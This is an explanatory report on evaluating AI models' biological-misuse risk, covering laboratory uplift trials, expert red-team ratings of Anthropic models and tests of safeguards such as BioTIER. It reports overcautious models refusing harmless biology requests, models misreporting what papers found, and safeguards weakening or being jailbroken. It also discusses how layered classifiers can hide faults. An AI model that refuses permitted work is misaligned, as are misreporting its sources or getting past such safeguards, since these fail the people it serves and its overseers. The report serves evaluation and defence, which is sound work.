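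The strongest direct evidence on why people failed is for poor planning, at least in cloning. Of the 48 people with access to models who requested materials and then failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked. Frequent wrong advice from the models was at least partly responsible. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

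How participants used the models probably mattered as well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failed experiment would be useful to an adviser. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier use helped with cell culture, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out that heavier users had more than twice the odds of success, or that they had lower odds. They also measured use by how much people typed, which doesn't capture the quality of their questions. Participants with access to a model lost faith in the models between the second and eighth weeks, while people in the internet-only group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

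When a novice gets a wrong cloning plan from a model, it is hard to tell whether the prompting or the model was at fault. If an expert could have got the right plan from the same mid-2025 model by supplying the right information, that would suggest the novice's prompting was the problem. But a 2026 model might produce the right plan from the same vague question, which would suggest the older model was the problem. For predicting risk, it matters more that models are making fewer mistakes and depending less on the user's skill.

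Some conditions of the trial made success easier, and others made it harder. Participants had a fully stocked, working laboratory, which a real novice would have to find, pay for and set up. The organisers had also simplified some of the tasks, particularly cloning. But participants had only 156 hours in total, and they could not study at home, message anyone or post questions on a forum. A determined person might work for a year and ask for help. These conditions applied to both groups, so they explain the low success rates better than the lack of a difference between them. However, the low rates also made any difference hard to detect.

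Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt, and they had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. Someone who spent six weeks on cell culture had little time for anything else. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't cleanly separate the models' effect on a later task from the effects of timing and of which participants reached it.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

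A much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no wet-lab experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model. Both groups attempted a routine, harmless three-day experiment with bacteria.

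Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had completed it. A final laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. If ChatGPT had no effect, the group using it would still lead by at least this much about 26% of the time on the first attempt and about half the time after two attempts. Specialists helped people who got stuck, so the second attempt does not show what a novice can do alone.

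The numbers therefore provide very little evidence about uplift, and Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They learned more from watching the volunteers. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down. A written test of biological knowledge would probably have missed both problems.

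From this experience they argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because people vary too much and the trials are too small. They would rather record in detail what participants do, which mistakes they make and where the model helps or misleads them. They also recommend dividing the work into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that someone who fails at the start still provides evidence about the rest.

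The reanalysis of the Active Site trial shows the value of this kind of record-keeping. The comparison of success rates showed that models had made little difference to cloning, but researchers needed notebooks and transcripts to find out why. Still, detailed observation can't replace a control group. Without one, researchers who watched 27 people use the wrong materials might have concluded that models made novices worse, but Hong and colleagues found that people relying on the internet requested the correct materials at a similar rate. A good trial needs both a control group and detailed records, and the records add relatively little cost once people are already in the laboratory.

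Romero-Severson and colleagues also want tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most of the control group can do leaves little room for uplift. Their own experiment did not meet this standard, because three of five people completed the task without a model. Active Site's core sequence did meet it, but almost nobody could complete the sequence with AI either. A very hard task is good for detecting a model that greatly expands what novices can do, but it can easily miss moderate help. Active Site's measure of progress through intermediate steps is a sensible compromise, provided that getting further brings people closer to finishing.

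### Can trials keep up with the models?

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year, according to a post for METR by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can organise such a study is a bigger obstacle than money. By Righetti's figures, the VCT cost about $0.4 million to make and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, so a trial is not vastly more expensive than a good benchmark.

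Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti argues that much of a benchmark's value lay in showing that models were still worse than experts, and that most benchmarks lose this value within months. Righetti adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model costs little. However, comparing that model with the others requires a separate group. Splitting the same 153 people into three groups instead of two would leave 51 in each and give the trial even less power.

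A bigger trial would also be expensive. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with the roughly 880 people needed to reliably detect a doubling of the odds would cost about $11 million. It would cost less if Righetti is right about fixed costs, and companies could share the cost.

Finding enough time is harder, because developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The organisers gave participants two of them part-way through, GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The results were published in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November, so the best laboratory evidence at the end of 2026 is about models that are more than a year old.

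Righetti therefore proposes supplementing the benchmarks that developers run for each release with a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check what the scores mean. OpenAI's o3, for example, outscored most virologists on the VCT, but the Active Site trial showed that access to o3 and similar models helped novices little in the laboratory. This makes a VCT score like o3's a less alarming sign of what novices can do than it first seemed. But the trial doesn't show what novices could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about 17 points higher. Only another trial could show whether novices' laboratory performance has risen with the scores.

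Righetti states that the plan works only where a developer can reverse its decision. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can strengthen the safeguards afterwards. For a model with published weights, the trial would have to come before the release. The plan also fails if the possible harm between two trials is too great to accept.

Trials may also underestimate what people can do later. Many users are slow to learn to use a model well, and outside developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful. For both reasons, Righetti doesn't want trials to be the only basis for a decision, and urges developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

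Some of the updating can happen without new participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large trials to find the exact points where a model helps or misleads people, and turning those points into tests that developers can run on every new model. Testing current models on the planning stage, where so many of Active Site's participants failed, is a step in this direction. It would quickly show whether a new model still makes the old mistakes, but not which obstacle participants would meet next, so it would have to supplement repeat trials rather than replace them.

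After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that about 7% of people with access to models would complete the core sequence in a repeat trial in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these forecasts well before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure at cloning began with a bad plan. Given that finding and the progress in models since the forecasts, 7% looks too low.

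### Nobody has published a laboratory trial with experts

Both trials tested novices. No published trial appears to have measured how much a language model helps trained biologists in the laboratory. This gap is serious because the CB-2 threshold is about skilled teams, and novices who struggle to culture cells provide almost no evidence about it.

Trained biologists might get more uplift from a model than novices, or less. They would probably have recognised many of the faulty plans that stopped Active Site's participants, so they could use a model's good advice and ignore the bad. But they could complete most of Active Site's tasks without AI, which leaves little room for improvement. A trial with experts would need harder tasks, or tasks outside the participants' specialty, and might have to measure time saved as well as success.

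Righetti expects such trials to be substantially harder to run. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than students. When the aim is something new, there is no established procedure for judging success, and research that could also have harmful uses needs closer oversight. Righetti thinks these problems can be overcome and wants pilot studies to begin now.

Active Site intends to repeat its trial and has said the method could be extended to PhD students. In November 2026, Reflection was in the early stages of laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam. Until someone publishes laboratory results for trained people, the evidence on how much AI helps experts will come from written exercises and the experts' own opinions.

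## What do biology experts contribute, and how far can their judgement be trusted?

No published laboratory trial has tested how much a model helps trained biologists, so testers mostly have to ask them. Biologists also do much of the work for the other kinds of test. They write the tasks, provide the baselines, probe the model for abilities that nobody thought to test, and grade answers that a computer can't.

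### Four jobs

Good tasks have to be written by people who have done the kind of work being tested. Even virologists submitted some questions for the VCT that SecureBio had to discard, because non-experts could answer them with a web search. A developer's own staff would probably have written more questions like that. Anthropic built its long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Outside authors can also keep the answers private. Dyno's sequences are unpublished, so Anthropic is confident that its models didn't see them in training.

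A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a specialist would get. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the VCT, more than twice the virologists' average, though 58% would be a poor mark in most exams. Anthropic has no human baseline for its test on virus shells, so it compares its models with an existing prediction program. Mythos 5.1 beat the program, but nobody knows whether it would beat a specialist. A developer that sets a human baseline on its own could also make a model look safer by recruiting stronger experts or giving them more time.

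The people who test a model need to be able to tell when it is wrong. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its own STEM fellows to try much the same design task as its outside experts. The experts' scenarios were rated largely feasible, while the fellows' plans were rated only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the practical details. Anthropic also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. A panel without experts could therefore fail to draw out what the model can do, or believe its errors. Biologists may be poor at getting the best from a model, so in one exercise Anthropic paired each of them with a specialist in language models.

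Developers are more tempted to automate grading than any other job that experts do. Anthropic plans to drop an automated DNA-design test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work. The scoring can reject approaches that might be valid and pass some that would fail in a laboratory. Human graders can catch such mistakes, but if they work for the developer, they have an interest in the result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic had Deloitte grade its 2025 trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people in that trial had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. The institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, listed no such trial for the six other developers it reviewed.

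### Why the CB-2 decision now depends on experts

Benchmarks used to settle more of the question, because models often failed them. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the virologists' baseline on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had passed most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for its automated biology tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, where scores above 0.80 count as notable. It passed the lower threshold on the sequence-design task but missed the higher one, and it fell well short on the DNA-design test.

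Anthropic describes its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision about models of this class. A model that couldn't predict how a biological sequence behaves would be unlikely to design a useful new one, so failing would be reassuring, but passing wouldn't settle whether it could. Anthropic adds that the tests are time-limited and designed to elicit specific abilities, so they may miss a general improvement that makes biological research more productive.

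Most of what remains for experts to assess is originality and strategic judgement. A question can be marked automatically only if somebody already knows the answer, so automatic marking can't test whether a model can produce a new idea. A strategic judgement may take years to prove right or wrong, but a specialist can give an opinion on it the same day.

### How the experts rated Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's red teamers each developed a catastrophic scenario with the model, then rated it for uplift and feasibility. The uplift scale runs from 0 to 4. The feasibility scale runs from 0 (fundamental errors across several steps) to 3 (a credible route that a motivated expert could follow without major changes). Anthropic published the definition of every level.

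The biologists' median rating for uplift was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, but a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert, which matters most for CB-2 because that threshold concerns replacing such experts.

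The biologists' median hasn't changed for some time. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, also gives a median of 2, from a panel of at least 12 experts in April 2026. Biologists who had tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. Yet five of six biology and chemistry scores that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.1 were higher than any earlier Claude model's, including the protein design score, which rose from 42% to 46%.

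The experts may be right that these gains make no difference to someone doing the work, or the scale may be too coarse to register them. To move from 2 to 3, a model has to go from saving an expert time to matching a knowledgeable specialist. With a new model every month or two, the median could stay at 2 through several real improvements and then jump.

Another exercise tested more directly whether a model can replace expertise. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group paired five biologists with language-model specialists and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a plant-disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. If the generalists did as well as the plant-disease specialists, that would suggest the model had supplied the knowledge they lacked.

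In the earlier exercise with Mythos 5, the generalists did better overall. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to show which group is better. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten.

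The Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists using the model largely overcame their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees. This counts against the claim that the model can't replace scarce experts. But the specialists noticed things the model had missed, such as a trade-off between several of the plants' resistance genes. Matching an ordinary specialist is also a lower standard than CB-2, which concerns world-leading specialists.

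Anthropic based its decision more on the model's weaknesses than on any of these scores. Reviewers rarely saw an approach they considered new, and the model tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. It built on weak questions instead of challenging them, though the fellows reported that it pushed back on some of their weak ideas. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found, an error that only someone who knows the field is likely to catch. Anthropic used the same list three weeks later for Claude Opus 5.5 and placed it below CB-2, partly because it hadn't improved on several of these weaknesses.

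### Sixteen hours with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, after a larger exercise of this kind. The exercise used two stand-in problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements, with 16 participants for each. Participants had 16 hours to write a report with the model's help, and graders scored the reports.

The results that Mowshowitz quotes from the system card mention no control group. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports unaided would have taken 15 working days. The participants' 16 hours equal two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the work more than seven times faster. 13 of the 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth problem said they couldn't have finished in that time without the model.

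People who have just spent two days with a model are well placed to say where it helped, but not how they would have managed without it. In the Active Site trial, participants without a model became more convinced over eight weeks that one would have helped them, yet those with one were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Similar overconfidence in the model's help could inflate the estimates here. A control group of even five or six people would have shown how far an unaided team gets in 16 hours.

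The feasibility ratings were much weaker. No report scored above 3 out of 10, and the best overall came from a team with expertise in bacteriophages. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem and overstated the originality of minor variations on existing work. Some teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so a better set-up might have produced better reports.

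The graders estimated that Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, saved 8.4 working days, so by that measure the newer model was nearly twice as valuable, but its feasibility scores still didn't exceed 3 out of 10. Both main results can be true because a model can do a lot of labour on a plan that wouldn't work. Feasibility seems more relevant to CB-2, since the threshold depends on whether a team could do without its best specialist, not on how many days it saves. The days saved would matter more for a team that already has the specialist.

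### Few experts and no stated line

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision depended too much on a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten. The chemistry ratings show why this matters. Three chemists gave scores of 3, 3 and 0. The average is 2, but a standard 95% interval extends more than four points either side of it, on a scale only four points long, so these scores are almost no help in predicting what a fourth chemist would think.

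A small panel is an even bigger problem when the reassuring result is that none of the experts saw something. If one in ten qualified experts could get a world-class insight out of the model, a panel of nine would have a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of including no such expert, and a panel of 30 would have a 4% chance. Missing these experts matters because an attacker needs only one.

The red teamers also rated scenarios that they had developed themselves. They know these scenarios better than anyone, but they may find it hard to separate the model's contribution from their own, and they may be fond of the result. They rated their scenarios for Mythos 5.1 as largely feasible, whereas the graders of the later exercise gave no report more than 3 out of 10. The tasks and scales were different, so this doesn't prove that the red teamers were too generous. Having someone else rate the same scenarios would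 help to show whether they were.

Mowshowitz has made a broader complaint for most of 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for Opus 5. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mowshowitz described the CB-2 tests as "largely vibe checks". Models kept saturating the formal tests, and the rest didn't seem very precise. Mowshowitz thinks relying on such judgements is acceptable while the people in charge act responsibly, and believes that Anthropic and OpenAI largely have. It would not be acceptable if a company were looking for a reason to go ahead, so Mowshowitz doesn't think it can be the basis for robust regulation.

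The term "vibe checks" is unfair to some of the evidence. Rating a scenario against written definitions is more disciplined than giving an impression, and independent specialists graded the crop-disease exercise. The criticism is much stronger against the final step, in which Anthropic turns all these ratings into a yes or no, because it has published no rule for doing so. After Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it. If each model is only a little better than the last and no number counts as too high, a model could pass the threshold without any single result that would require Anthropic to say so. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch such a change in advance.

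### The case for a mixed portfolio

There are good reasons not to judge a model's risk by one score. Nobody knows which feasibility score corresponds to a real weapon, so any cut-off would be partly arbitrary. A single test can also saturate, and a developer that knows which test counts may improve the score without changing the danger. Anthropic instead combines automated tests, red teaming and exercises with people, and says it uses the reports from people because automated tests aren't enough for models of this class.

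Different methods also make different mistakes. If three methods would each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time (0.3³). The gain is smaller when the methods share a flaw. Most participants in Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1 used the same earlier version of the model, so any weakness specific to that version could have affected both the red teaming and the crop-disease exercise.

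A portfolio of evidence also lets people choose which results to believe after seeing them. For Mythos 5.1, someone could have argued that the model was dangerous by citing the automated tests it had passed and the generalists who nearly matched specialists, or argued for release by citing the median of 2 and the list of weaknesses. Anthropic's reading is reasonable, and the outside reviewers shared it. But a portfolio guards against error only if the developer decides beforehand how to weigh its parts.

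### Experts misjudged the Active Site trial

The forecasts for the Active Site trial offer a rare chance to compare expert opinion with actual results. The median forecast for success on the core tasks was 12% without models, almost twice the real rate, and 27% with them, about five times the real rate.

The virologists, who know this kind of work best, were the furthest off, forecasting 40% for people with AI models. Perhaps steps that have become routine for them no longer look difficult.

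This matters for red teaming because a feasibility rating is also a prediction that something on paper will work in practice. The experts' forecasts were too alarming, but that doesn't mean testers should discount every expert's warning. The forecasts were about beginners, and experts may be better at judging what a model does for people like themselves. Experts may also underestimate risk, for example by dismissing a model's idea as unoriginal when it could be useful to someone else.

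### Making expert judgement easier to check

The simplest remedy is to ask more experts, as the outside reviewers recommended. Going from 3 experts to 12 would halve the uncertainty in an average rating, if the new experts disagreed as much as the original ones. But more experts cost more and take longer to organise, and the reviewers worry that such exercises will become impractical as models improve faster. The reviewers also want new automated tests for CB-2, and noted that Anthropic seemed to have introduced none since May 2026.

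More graders help only if readers can see how much they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because most plans are bad. Two graders who each reject 90% of plans would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agreed on 91%, that would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, giving a score of 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between graders. Anthropic's chart of individual ratings for Mythos 5.1 is a good start, since it lets readers see that one chemist gave a 0, but calculating kappa would require several people to grade the same scenario.

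Graders should also not know which model they are judging, just as Active Site's staff didn't know whose samples they were assessing. Anthropic could mix reports written with a new model among older ones. If the older reports scored higher than they had the first time, the graders' standards would have shifted, and the new scores would need correcting.

A rubric fixed in advance stops graders from adjusting their standards to fit the result. Anthropic already uses one for individual ratings, but not for the decision based on them. It could announce that it will treat CB-2 as crossed if two experts give a model a 4, or if a team of generalists scores above 6 out of 10 for feasibility. These numbers are invented and any real ones would be debatable, but readers could see when a model had passed them. Anthropic could also say beforehand what would count as fixing each weakness on its list of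 disqualifying ones. Comparisons over time also require a stable threshold, and Anthropic updated its threshold for novel weapons in 2026. When a definition changes, rating the same model under both versions would show how much of the difference in ratings comes from the wording.

Recording experts' forecasts before the results are known would show whose judgement deserves the most weight. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. Across the individual participants who had a model in the Active Site trial, a forecast of 27% scores about 0.10 and the virologists' 40% about 0.17, while a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.05. One trial is too little to rank anyone, but a panel that forecast the results of every exercise would build up a record.

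Forecasts can only be checked against outcomes, though, and nobody should carry out a catastrophic scenario to see whether an expert rated it correctly. A laboratory could instead use harmless stand-in problems, trying a few of the plans that graders had scored, including some they had rejected, to see which ones work.

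## How do testers find out whether safeguards work?

Benchmarks, trials and expert panels estimate how much a model could help an attacker, but not whether the attacker would get that help from the released product, which has safeguards meant to withhold it. Developers have to test those safeguards separately. A very capable model with excellent safeguards may be as useless to an attacker today as a weak model with none, but only the capable model becomes dangerous if somebody bypasses the safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that developers report both how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.

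### One layer at a time

In normal use, one layer of protection can hide another's faults. If a classifier blocks a request, testers can't see whether the model would have refused it. If the classifier misses 5% of hazardous requests, the model answers 10% of them, and these failures are unrelated, 0.5% of hazardous requests get past both. If a training error then made the model stop refusing altogether, 5% would get through. That is ten times as many, but a test of the whole product with 20 hazardous requests would still have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁰). With the classifier switched off, the same 20 requests would expose the fault at once.

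Testers still need to try the layers together, because the layers' failures may be related. If the requests that fool the classifier also tend to fool the model, the share that gets through both could be as high as 5% even when each layer works as well as before.

Vetted access, which gives approved customers looser safeguards, is harder to test. Testers can use an approved account to see what it unlocks, and they can check separately whether the application process rejects the people it should. Even if the process passed, some doubt would remain, because approved users might share their accounts, and identity is easier to verify than intentions. GovAI wants developers to judge the safeguards for each major version of a product, since one model may come with different protections for different customers. It also says that today's evaluations mostly cover the model's own safeguards and leave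 out access controls and monitoring after release.

### The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards switched on. On one hazardous task, the results were:

| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, early variant | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

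GPT-6 Astra had refused every request on this task when its classifiers were off, but the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused hardly more often than the version whose safeguards OpenAI had removed. OpenAI supplied the updated variant after SecureBio reported the problem.

The classifiers blocked every request to the production versions. If SecureBio had tested only those versions, it would have measured 100% refusal both before and after the repair and missed the fault.

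The updated variant's perfect score doesn't show whether the repair works on other requests, because it comes from the same set of requests that exposed the problem. A model repaired by training on similar examples may score perfectly on that set but still answer related requests outside it. New requests written after the repair would be a harder test. Testers should also check that the repaired model still answers harmless questions, since a model can reach 100% by refusing too much.

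According to the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI then changed the conditions under which the models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's plain reporting but described the problem as only partly mitigated.

Safeguards can get much worse between versions even when a model's abilities barely change, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer may have good reason to skip an expensive uplift trial for a model no more capable than the last one, but that reasoning doesn't extend to safeguard tests, which are cheap to repeat.

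### Refusing the right requests

A model that refused every question about biology would do perfectly on a test of hazardous requests. SecureBio designed BioTIER to catch this by including harmless requests too. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, explain that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the reviewers had to agree before including it. The prompts fall into three tiers:

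- **Catastrophe Avoidance:** 249 prompts about a narrow range of very dangerous topics, which models should refuse for practically everyone.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern:** 149 prompts about research that people could misuse, which models should answer only for verified researchers.
- **Related Biology:** 144 harmless prompts, which models should answer for anyone.

A model gets one score for the share of the 398 prompts in the top two tiers that it refuses, and another for the share of the 144 harmless prompts that it answers. Many of the harmless prompts are deliberately close to dangerous subjects. The specialists also varied the tone, length and framing of the prompts, so a filter that only looks for alarming words should do badly.

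Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. They counted a block by the developer's system as a refusal. They graded most other replies by having three smaller AI models vote on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply counted as an answer even if it included warnings, but as a refusal if it offered only vague generalities. The three grading models agreed on about 96% of the replies they graded.

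Three invented models show why both scores are necessary:

| | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 98% |
| Model C | 90% | 50% |

Model C is never better than the others, but publishing only one of the two scores could hide this. B and C would look equally good if a developer published only the scores for refusing hazardous requests, although C turns away half of all harmless ones. With only the scores for harmless requests, A and C would look equally bad, although C lets through ten times as many hazardous requests as A.

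Choosing between A and B is harder, and depends on how people use the product. If 100 out of every 100,000 biology requests are hazardous, A answers one of these and B answers ten. But A also blocks 49,950 harmless requests, compared with 1,998 for B. A therefore blocks roughly 5,300 more harmless requests for each additional hazardous one it blocks. This might be justified if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, but not if the answer is already in a textbook.

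Real models vary both in how many hazardous prompts they refuse and in how many harmless ones they answer. Of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested on BioTIER, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal rate on hazardous prompts (96.4%) but the lowest answer rate on harmless ones (76.3%). Most of the 52 answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of those also answered most of the hazardous ones. SecureBio separately tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones.

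A developer can nevertheless raise a model's refusal score with little effect on its score on harmless prompts. When Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026, its refusal score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless prompts had changed by at most about two points. Its refusals had also changed from replies written by the model to blocks by Google's system, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a classifier.

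Even the two scores together leave out important detail. A model would get a refusal score of 63% if it refused all 249 prompts in the most dangerous tier and none of the 149 in the middle tier. It would get the same score if it refused the whole middle tier but only 100 of the most dangerous prompts, which would be much more worrying. GovAI therefore recommends that developers break down their results by category of biological risk.

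Marshall and colleagues broke the results down by subject and found that a single theme accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts wrongly answered by the four models that refused most often. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme, whose name the researchers withheld for safety. Developers can use a finding like this to fix a specific weakness that an overall score of 95% would have made easy to overlook.

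### The score at launch goes out of date

Safeguards also changed after release in models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks of their first evaluation, using the same prompts and grading. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts fell by 15 percentage points, and Grok 4.20's fell by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed about the same.

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from October and early November. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the 144 harmless prompts on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Even the higher figure was well below the lowest score among the 52 models in the original study.

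Over roughly the same month, the refusal score of xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The model was already answering 97–99% of the harmless prompts, so loosening its safeguards could not have raised that figure much. By BioTIER's measure, Anthropic's change had almost no downside, whereas xAI's weakened refusals for little benefit. But xAI may have meant to allow some of the dual-use requests that, under BioTIER's criteria, a model should refuse from the general public.

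Both changes came from how many requests the companies' systems blocked, which indicates that the developers had adjusted their classifiers. A developer can do this at any time without changing the model's name, so a safeguard score in a system card measures one configuration on one date. The launch figures could make Opus 5.5 look much less useful, and Grok 4.7 look safer, than they have since become.

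Developers should repeat the test whenever they change a classifier, and publish the date and configuration with each score. Outside testers usually can't tell when a classifier has changed, so they have to test at regular intervals. The right interval depends on how long a fault could go unnoticed without doing serious harm. If testers run BioTIER once a month, a sudden fault could go unnoticed for up to a month, or about two weeks on average.

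### The cost of blocking too much

Constantin reports that excessive blocking by Claude Fable 5 became a running joke. One observer said that even after Anthropic loosened the safeguards, the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic had expected its broad block at launch to frustrate biologists, but believed that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release for everyone by weeks or months.

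A classifier needs a definition of what to block. Anthropic's is a set of written rules it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in the summer of 2026 to describe harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The new version, announced in August, cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now get help with subjects like laboratory results and symptoms, and healthcare professionals could use Fable 5 for more of their clinical work. The model still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

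The 85% figure shows that the new classifier blocked fewer requests, but not that it was better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. For example, if the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, the new one would block 150. If those 150 included all 20 dangerous requests, the classifier would have improved a great deal. If they included only three, Anthropic could have got the same result by randomly letting through 85% of the requests the old classifier blocked.

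Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That check matters more for safety than the 85% figure, but "generally" is too vague to judge the result. Refusal scores on the same hazardous prompts before and after the change would have been much more informative.

Anthropic also kept a safety margin, meaning the classifier blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. Some margin is sensible because no classifier can draw the line perfectly. The harm the margin does depends on who asks the questions near that line. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that overcautious models mostly refuse harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, and seldom refuse questions about biology in general. These questions cover a small part of biology, but that part includes the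 work of many virologists and biosecurity researchers.

BioTIER probably understates how much safeguards hinder verified researchers. A model gets full marks for refusing all 149 prompts in the middle tier, although SecureBio thinks verified researchers should be able to get answers to them. A model with perfect scores could therefore be of little use to a virologist. Testers could address this by separately scoring how a model responds to vetted users. It should still refuse to answer the 249 most dangerous prompts for them, but it should answer the other 293.

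Broad blocking also protects less when people can get the same help elsewhere. BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts include only ten that all 52 models consistently refused. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if anyone can download a very capable model that rarely refuses. This is less of a problem while the protected model is clearly better than the alternatives, which is most likely just after its release. It is therefore reasonable for a developer to block broadly at launch and narrow the block as it improves its classifier. But broad blocking hinders biologists from the first day, so the developer needs to keep measuring how much.

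### When testers can't get through

Getting a hazardous answer from a product shows that its safeguards can fail. If a tester doesn't get one, the safeguards may be strong, or the tester may not have found their weakness.

Even a long run of refusals leaves some uncertainty. If a product refuses all 300 hazardous requests in a test, its true failure rate for such requests could still be as high as about 1%, using the standard 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of trials. This calculation also assumes that the test requests are typical of those an attacker would send, but real attackers can learn from each refusal and concentrate on whatever seems weakest. BioTIER puts each prompt to the model directly and in English. It doesn't test other languages, longer conversations or jailbreaks, and Marshall and colleagues warn that a model with a high score could still be vulnerable to any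 of these.

A failed attempt to break a safeguard is more reassuring when the testers are skilled. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness. If a team that would find such a weakness 60% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 29%. If the team would find it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. A report that red teamers found no way through is therefore hard to interpret without some evidence of how skilled they were.

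One way to get that evidence would be to give the testers a version with a known fault, without telling them, and see whether they find it. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was an accidental test of this sort. SecureBio found the fault, which is good evidence that its methods can detect a missing layer of refusals, but much weaker evidence that they would detect a subtle weakness in a classifier.

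Developers also reuse attacks that worked in the past. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks. Testers can repeat old attacks to check whether known weaknesses have returned, but they need new attacks to find unknown ones.

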